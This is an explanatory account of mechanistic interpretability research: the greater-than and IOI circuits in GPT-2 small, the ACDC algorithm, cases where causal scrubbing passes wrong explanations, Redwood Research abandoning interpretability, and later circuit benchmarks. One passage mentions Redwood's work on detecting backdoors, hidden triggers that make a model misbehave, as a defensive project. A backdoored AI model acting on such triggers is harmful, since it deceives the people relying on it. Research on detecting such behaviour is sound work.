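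The choice of replacements also limits what the circuit explains. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied a similar task, in which GPT-2 small completes a number range after "The organization estimates that", a number and a hyphen. Heads 5.6 and 6.1 seemed to help the model detect a number before the hyphen. When the researchers added noise to the number that these heads received, the probability of a number coming next fell from 88.1% to 82.5% for head 5.6 and to 83.9% for head 6.1. When they substituted a different number, the probability barely changed. Using the 01 sentences as replacements would likewise miss components that only detect that a year is present. The greater-than circuit therefore explains how the model uses the start year, but not how it determines that a year should come next.

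Causal scrubbing would also have tested what happens inside the circuit. If the heads only pass on the start year, their activations should be interchangeable between any two sentences whose start years end in the same two digits. Causal scrubbing could replace a head's activation on the sentence about 1732 with its activation on "The voyage lasted from the year 1632 to the year 16". If the MLPs were also using something else from the heads, such as the noun, this swap could lower the score. Hanna and Liu's test always ran the circuit on the original sentence, so it couldn't detect this. The test supports their claim about which components matter, but the evidence for what those components compute comes mainly from attention patterns and the logit lens.

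### Where the circuit works and where it misfires

The researchers also tested the circuit on other sentences. When they kept only the original circuit, GPT-2 retained 98.8% of its performance on "The war started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17", where YY stands for any two digits. It retained 88.9% on a sentence about a range of prices. On a rising sequence of years it retained only 67.8%, but adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised this to 90.3%.

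GPT-2 also uses the circuit when it shouldn't. If a prompt gives the year a war ended and the model has to fill in the year it started, the model still predicts a later year, and path patching showed that it uses the same components to do so. It makes the same mistake with years BC. On "17YY is smaller than 17", where the circuit would have helped, the model uses other components and repeats YY.

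Hanna and colleagues concluded that the mechanism lies somewhere between memorization and a general ability to compare numbers. The MLPs might have memorized which years follow each start year, but the model would still need to recognize when to use this information and find the right year in the sentence, which it does in several contexts.

### ACDC: automating the search

Hanna and Liu found their circuit by patching components, inspecting the results and deciding where to look next. Conmy and colleagues automated this step with an algorithm called Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC). A researcher supplies a dataset, a matching set of corrupted inputs and a threshold. The algorithm then removes edges from the model's graph:

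1. Start with the full graph, at the output node.
2. Take an edge leading into the current node and replace the activation it carries with the one from a corrupted input.
3. Measure how much further this moves the model's predictions from the original ones. If the change is below the threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, keep it.
4. When all the edges into the node have been tested, move to the next node back and repeat.

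The standard measure in step 3 is KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero only if they are identical. Researchers can use a task-specific score instead. A lower threshold keeps more edges.

On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 small, and Hanna and Liu had already found all 68 by hand. ACDC therefore avoided wrong edges, but it recovered only about a quarter of the hand-found circuit, which has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' reconstruction.

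The result also depended on the settings. The successful run used probability difference as its measure, with a threshold of 0.01585. To judge ACDC across many thresholds, the researchers calculated how well it distinguished the hand-found edges from the rest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On greater-than, it scored 0.853 with KL divergence but only 0.461 with probability difference. The researchers said this sensitivity was a sign that the method wasn't very robust. They also warned that circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard, since they probably contain unnecessary edges and lack some important ones.

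ACDC has trouble with backup heads. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce a behavior. ACDC discards the first because the second still works, and then has to keep the second. The resulting circuit performs the task but omits half of the mechanism. ACDC also tends to miss heads that make the right answer less likely. On the IOI task, it found these only at a very low threshold, where it kept 443 edges and included several heads that Wang and colleagues hadn't identified.

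Conmy and colleagues said that causal scrubbing had inspired ACDC, and they compared the two in an appendix. Each step of ACDC amounts to a causal scrubbing test of a very simple hypothesis, in which every connection either matters or doesn't. ACDC never swaps activations in the parts that matter, and the other parts all receive activations from the same corrupted input. As in the greater-than study, the test therefore doesn't show what a component computes.

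These restrictions make each test much faster than full causal scrubbing, but ACDC has many edges to test. One IOI run took eight minutes on a high-end graphics processor after the researchers simplified the graph, and runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours. The researchers thought ACDC could do a coarse search and causal scrubbing could then test what information each component represents. This partly answers Nanda's question about whether causal scrubbing could find circuits as well as check them.

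Faster methods soon followed. *Unboxing the Black Box* describes attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of every replacement at once. It needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, instead of a separate run for each replacement. Syed and colleagues applied the method to edges, and Conmy and colleagues called it very effective in a later version of their paper.

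### Later tests of the greater-than circuit

Conmy and colleagues also retested the circuit found by hand. On 100 of Hanna and Liu's sentences, the probability difference was 84% for the full model and 72% for the circuit, or about 86% of the full model's. This is close to the earlier result, but the circuit was slightly different. Hanna and Liu had left all the early inputs to the heads' queries intact. Conmy and colleagues kept only the ones from the early MLPs, because including them all would have more than doubled the circuit's size.

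In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire examined the task with a newer tool, the cross-layer transcoder. This is a separate network trained to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs using only a few active features at a time, in the hope that the features will be easier to interpret than neurons. Goodfire trained one on GPT-2 small and looked for the features that most affected the model's answer to "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17".

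Some features resembled the neurons Hanna and Liu had found, and many of the strongest favored large numbers. But the features were messier overall. One favored years from about 10 to 30, and only when the start year was between 6 and 14. Another affected the answer only when the start year was 11. A feature that favored even numbers after odd start years was also influential, although being even has nothing to do with being later. One of the more influential features favored small numbers, which is the wrong direction for this task.

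The narrow features look more like entries in a lookup table than a general comparison, which fits the possibility that GPT-2 memorized the answers. But the evidence is limited because Goodfire chose all the features using a single sentence about 1711, which made features specialized for nearby years especially likely to appear. Goodfire also measured each feature's effect on the answer separately, and for several features the effect didn't match the kinds of text that activated them. The researchers suggested that combining results from many sentences might produce a cleaner circuit, closer to the one Hanna and Liu described.

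## What the method missed, and how Redwood reassessed it (2023 to 2026)

Researchers need models whose workings they already know to find out when causal scrubbing passes wrong explanations. In March 2023, Jérémy Scheurer, David Lindner and colleagues tested the method on small computations they had written themselves. They thanked Redwood for providing its causal scrubbing code, computing time and access to the REMIX materials, but didn't describe themselves as participants in the program.

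Their first computation added four digits from left to right. For [4, 9, 6, 1], it computed 4 + 9 = 13, 13 + 6 = 19, and 19 + 1 = 20. The researchers wrote 24 hypotheses, one for each order of the digits, and tested each with 10,000 resamples. The correct order had a scrubbed loss (mean squared error) of 0, compared with 68.2 for shuffled labels. Switching only the first two digits didn't change the loss, because 4 + 9 and 9 + 4 give the same sum. The other hypotheses had higher losses, which grew with the number of steps they got wrong.

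To see why, suppose the hypothesis is that the first step adds the first and third digits. In [4, 9, 6, 1] those digits add up to 10, so the algorithm may take the first step's result from [3, 0, 7, 5], where they also add up to 10. But the first step really adds the first two digits, so its result changes from 13 to 3 and the final answer is wrong.

### Wrong explanations with perfect scores

The adding computation never made mistakes, so a bad swap could only make its output worse. When a model does make mistakes, some swaps correct them by accident. Scheurer and colleagues showed that these corrections can exactly offset the damage from other swaps, an effect they called cancellation.

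Their simplest example uses two bits. The right answer is the XOR of the two, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The model returns the first bit, and the false hypothesis is that it returns the second. Causal scrubbing therefore keeps the second bit fixed and draws the first at random.

| Input | Right answer | Model's answer | Original error | Average error after scrubbing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
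| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 01 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | | | **0.5** | **0.5** |

The average loss doesn't change, and Scheurer and colleagues counted this as 100% of the loss recovered. Strictly, the percentage is undefined here, because shuffled labels also give a loss of 0.5 and the formula divides zero by zero.

The second example avoids that problem because the model does better than chance. Its task is to add up a list of digits that ends in either 1 or −1, but its output is always 2 too high. The false hypothesis is that the model doesn't use the last number. For [4, 9, 6, 1], the right answer is 20 and the model outputs 22. If scrubbing replaces the final 1 with −1, the model outputs 20, an error of 0. For [4, 9, 6, −1], the right answer is 18, and the opposite swap makes the model output 22, an error of 4. Each kind of swap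 happens in a quarter of the runs. In the other half, the last number stays the same and the error is still 2, so the average error is also still 2. Shuffling the labels gives an average error of 6, so the false hypothesis recovers (6 − 2) / (6 − 2), or 100%.

Scheurer and colleagues made no claim about how often this happens in trained networks, but they expected it to be more likely when a model performs badly, since there are more errors for the swaps to correct. That is a concern for language models, which often can't predict the next word with any certainty.

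Redwood Research had described related failures when it published the method. A model may have a useful rule of thumb that sometimes gives the wrong answer, and other components that suppress it. On a dataset where the rule always works, those components only make the model's predictions worse. An explanation that leaves them out makes the rule look more effective than it is in the real model, which can hide the fact that the explanation also leaves out something helpful. For example, if scrubbing the inhibitory components lowers the loss by 0.3 and scrubbing an overlooked helpful component raises it by 0.3, the explanation looks complete. The IOI circuit contains inhibitory heads like these, which make the correct name less likely.

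Random interference can mislead in a similar way. If two noise terms in a model always have the same value, and each has a variance of 1, their sum has a variance of 4. If a hypothesis allows causal scrubbing to draw them separately, the variance falls to 2, so the scrubbed model is less noisy than the real one.

Redwood also built a case in which the hypothesis itself supplies the right answers. A model must guess a bit it cannot compute, or say "I don't know" for 0 points. In easy mode, a correct guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard mode, a correct guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. The best strategy is to guess in easy mode, for an average of 0.5 points, and say "I don't know" in hard mode.

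The false hypothesis is that the model gives the correct answer in hard mode. A hard question whose answer is 1 then counts as equivalent to an easy question on which the model guesses 1. Half the time, scrubbing replaces "I don't know" with a correct guess, which raises the hard-mode average from 0 to 5. The easy-mode average falls from 0.5 to 0.25. With both modes equally common, the overall average rises from 0.25 to about 2.6. A researcher would probably be suspicious of such a large improvement, but a smaller one could go unnoticed if it offset an error elsewhere in the explanation.

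### Possible fixes

The simplest remedy is to compare the loss before and after scrubbing on each example. In the sum with the offset, the error changes by 2 in half of the runs, so the average size of the change is 1 even though the average error stays the same. Scheurer and colleagues recommended looking at individual examples, and Redwood researchers told them they had started doing so.

Redwood preferred a different remedy, in which an adversary tries to disprove the hypothesis by making it more specific. Added detail can rule out swaps but never allow new ones. In the XOR example, the hypothesis allows swaps between 00 and 10, which create errors, and between 01 and 11, which remove them. An adversary can add detail that forbids the second kind, which raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.75 and shows that the hypothesis is false.

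This doesn't work for the sum with the offset. Whatever the adversary forbids, the remaining swaps turn 1 into −1 as often as the reverse, and the average error stays at 2. A commenter on Scheurer and colleagues' post suggested a harsher version, in which the adversary picks one replacement for a whole group of supposedly equivalent inputs. If every replacement ends in 1, the average error rises to 3. But looking for the worst case gives less information about how wrong a hypothesis is.

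Redwood also had no solution for an adversary who redraws the model's graph in a way incompatible with the original hypothesis. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI alignment theory, had spent some time on essentially the same problem without solving it.

A third proposal was to compare the outputs of the original and scrubbed models directly, for instance with KL divergence, the standard measure in ACDC. Shlegeris objected that researchers often want to explain an average, such as why a model does well on a certain dataset. If features in the model interfere with each other at random, an explanation gets a poor KL score unless it reproduces the same random errors on the same inputs, though those errors may not affect why the model does well or whether it will do well on new data. The objection is persuasive when researchers want to explain a model's success, but much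 less so when they want to explain its failures, because the errors are then part of what they need to understand.

None of these remedies can distinguish between two hypotheses that allow exactly the same swaps. Scheurer and colleagues illustrated this with a computation that takes two digits from 1 to 9, a and b, and checks whether 1/a is less than 1/b. The hypothesis was that it checks whether a is greater than b. The two checks are extensionally equivalent, meaning they give the same output for every input in the dataset, so the hypothesis passed with a loss of 0. But it doesn't describe the steps the computation takes, and the two checks can disagree on inputs outside the dataset. With a = 2 and b = −3, for example, a is greater than b, but 1/a is not less than 1/b.

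A Redwood researcher replied that this limit applies within each node of the interpretation graph. If the hypothesis is only that a model sorts a list, the test can't distinguish between two sorting algorithms. But if the hypothesis represents the intermediate steps of one algorithm as separate nodes, it should fail on a model that uses the other. Researchers can therefore reduce the problem with more specific hypotheses, but these bring the extra work and lower scores that Redwood had already encountered with the parenthesis classifier.

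### Scrubbing the IOI circuit

Variengien, who had co-written the IOI paper, later tested its circuit with causal scrubbing at Redwood. Everything outside the circuit ran on a sentence with the same template but random names. The first test scrubbed only the attention heads, since the paper hadn't studied the MLPs. The circuit retained 50% of the original gap between the scores for the right and wrong names. In the second test, Variengien kept only the direct connections between heads inside the circuit, and the figure fell to 22%.

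Both are far below the 87% in the original paper. The results varied widely between sentences, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. But Variengien used 100 sentences, so the standard error of each average is only about 6 points, and noise alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Variengien gave two reasons for it. First, replacing activations with those from other sentences did more damage in this case than replacing them with the averages the paper used. Second, causal scrubbing tests paths, whereas the paper's test kept or removed whole heads. In the paper's test, a head in the circuit could receive the correct output of any earlier head in the circuit, even where the circuit had no direct connection between them. For example, the name movers could receive the induction heads' correct output directly, which causal scrubbing prevented.

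Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than one would expect from the 87%, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the paper's claims. The circuit was probably still one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behavior. Many other paths also mattered, and Variengien did not know a concise way to describe them.

### What the percentages mean

Neither Variengien nor Shlegeris was sure how to interpret the numbers. A few months after the method came out, Shlegeris commented on Redwood Research's post that the biggest regret about the project was thinking that "loss explained" had a clear meaning. A low percentage could mean that an explanation was basically wrong, or that it was mostly right but lacked minor details.

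In that comment, Shlegeris recalled that the induction and parenthesis explanations had scored "numbers like 20% and 50%". The published scores were higher: 35% for the first induction hypothesis, 86% for the refined one and 72% for the full parenthesis hypothesis. The recalled figures are much closer to Variengien's two results for IOI, although Shlegeris didn't mention IOI there. Shlegeris went on to argue that a score of 95% would have supported the view that an explanation was basically correct, but that scores this low suggested the explanations were only partly correct. The published figures support that conclusion less strongly. A threshold like 95% also depends on what counts as 0%, which Redwood had defined differently in its two studies.

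When the first results came in around November 2022, Shlegeris had considered the explanations seriously incomplete. Shlegeris now thought they might be good enough for alignment work or might be nearly useless, and that the way to find out was to try using them. Researchers could still search for explanations with high scores, but they would judge a project by whether its explanations helped with a practical task, such as constructing inputs that fool the model or telling apart two mechanisms that produce the same behavior. Shlegeris compared this to language models, which developers train to predict text but judge by what they can do.

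The disagreement over standards continued in a December 2023 dialogue, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, between Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues (2023). Ryan Greenblatt had worked on causal scrubbing at Redwood. In an opening statement, one participant argued that interpretability was probably far from useful because it explained so little of models' performance. In the comments, John Wentworth endorsed Greenblatt's figure of 99% as a reasonable everyday standard and thought some purposes would require more. Rohin Shah replied that researchers were already looking for small sets of components that account for a behavior, but they couldn't recover 99% of the loss, even for a small piece of behavior, and keep the explanation simple.

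This is close to Nanda's original worry that causal scrubbing was too strict. If every explanation of a real language model fails the test, researchers can't use it to tell which explanations are useful. Shlegeris accepted that the explanations failed but concluded instead that the research itself wasn't working.

### Redwood leaves interpretability

In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, released in January 2026, Shlegeris and Greenblatt recalled that causal scrubbing had given unimpressive scores to several explanations they had believed were good. During a week-long break in REMIX in December 2022, Shlegeris thought about whether mechanistic interpretability was worth so much effort and became increasingly skeptical. Greenblatt remembered that they had already been much more pessimistic before REMIX began.

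These recollections date from about three years later, but they fit what Shlegeris wrote about is-versus-was predictions at the time of the announcement. In the podcast, Shlegeris and Greenblatt described that research, most of which Redwood never published. Greenblatt studied models with two to four layers, split their predictions into the effects of single words, pairs of words, and larger combinations, and read large amounts of web text to work out what each part did. The models used a great many small rules that adjusted one another, and Greenblatt found no simpler way to reproduce their predictions than to train another model.

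This led Greenblatt to criticize circuit research in general. Researchers may correctly show that a mechanism contributes to a behavior and then present it as the explanation. Unless they measure how much of the behavior it accounts for, they can miss many smaller mechanisms that together matter more. Greenblatt thought the earlier literature had led Redwood to overestimate how much researchers understood, but allowed that Redwood might not have read it carefully enough.

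Redwood's leaders also went through the problems that interpretability was supposed to solve, and for most of these problems they could think of an easier approach that didn't require a human-readable explanation. In the first half of 2023, Redwood looked for tasks where access to a model's internals would give an advantage over studying its behavior. One project tried to detect, while a model was running, backdoors (hidden triggers that make the model misbehave). The team started with complicated methods, some of them inspired by causal scrubbing, and eventually found that simple baselines worked better.

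Shlegeris gave the most negative assessment in reviewing Redwood's post in December 2023 or later. Shlegeris wrote that the main contribution of causal scrubbing was its negative results about interpretability, which led Redwood to abandon the field a few months later. Shlegeris was glad of that and wished Redwood had never worked on interpretability. Shlegeris believed that no one had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, and that it probably wasn't possible.

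Shlegeris still considered the metric by far the most reasonable one available. Few researchers had adopted it, partly because it was annoying to implement and partly because it made their explanations look bad. Researchers also weren't very interested in checking whether their explanations were faithful, and Redwood hadn't persuaded many people that a low score was a serious problem.

One researcher replied that the method had worked fairly well on tiny models. This researcher had written a separate implementation and used it to check published explanations of how small networks do modular arithmetic, and the explanations held up well. Others had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a set of interpretability puzzles. These results suggest that causal scrubbing doesn't reject every explanation, but they don't contradict Shlegeris, whose claim was about larger models.

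Shlegeris advised that people who wanted to use model internals should measure their success on practical tasks. Nanda's team later moved in a similar direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes giving up the goal of fully reverse-engineering models to work on problems where researchers can test whether their methods help.

### How researchers test circuits now

Circuit research continued without Redwood, and researchers have since tried to standardize the tests it uses. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with four tasks, including IOI and arithmetic, and five models, including GPT-2 small and the much larger Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark supplies a fixed replacement for every input, so two teams can't get different results by choosing different replacements.

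The benchmark scores a circuit by its faithfulness:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

The score is the model's preference for the original answer minus its preference for the answer to the replacement input. The formula has the same structure as loss recovered, but everyone uses the same kind of zero point.

Mueller and colleagues found that researchers had been using faithfulness both to find the components that help a model perform a task and to find every component that affects its behavior, including those that hurt performance. The benchmark therefore has two measures, which both combine results from circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The first rewards high faithfulness, even above 1. The second measures the distance from 1 in either direction, so a faithfulness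 of 1.2 counts as 0.2 away. The second measure therefore penalizes circuits that omit inhibitory components, an error that Redwood had warned could inflate a causal scrubbing score.

The researchers also trained a model to perform IOI with a circuit they had specified in advance. This let them compare the results with a known answer, as in Scheurer and colleagues' experiments.

These circuit scores don't measure what the components inside a circuit compute. The benchmark tests that in a separate track, where researchers identify the part of a model that represents a particular variable. They then check whether changing that part has the same effect as changing the variable in a simple algorithm. Causal scrubbing had tried to test both where a computation happens and what it computes, and to express the result as a single number.

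*Causal Abstraction*, whose final version appeared in May 2025, provides a common mathematical language for both kinds of test. It treats causal scrubbing as one of many related methods, including path patching and circuit analysis. In much of this work, researchers compare the model with the proposed algorithm directly by making the same change in both and checking whether the outputs still agree. Causal scrubbing only compares the model's performance before and after the swaps. A direct comparison would easily catch the XOR error, because the model returns the first bit, the hypothesis predicts the second, and the two differ on half of the inputs.

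The most widely used part of causal scrubbing today is probably its practice of replacing a component's activations with ones it would really produce on some input. Mueller and colleagues credit Chan and colleagues, among others, with the argument for this practice. Few people seem to use the full recursive algorithm. The known applications after 2023 are mostly to toy models, and the benchmark's measures don't require it.
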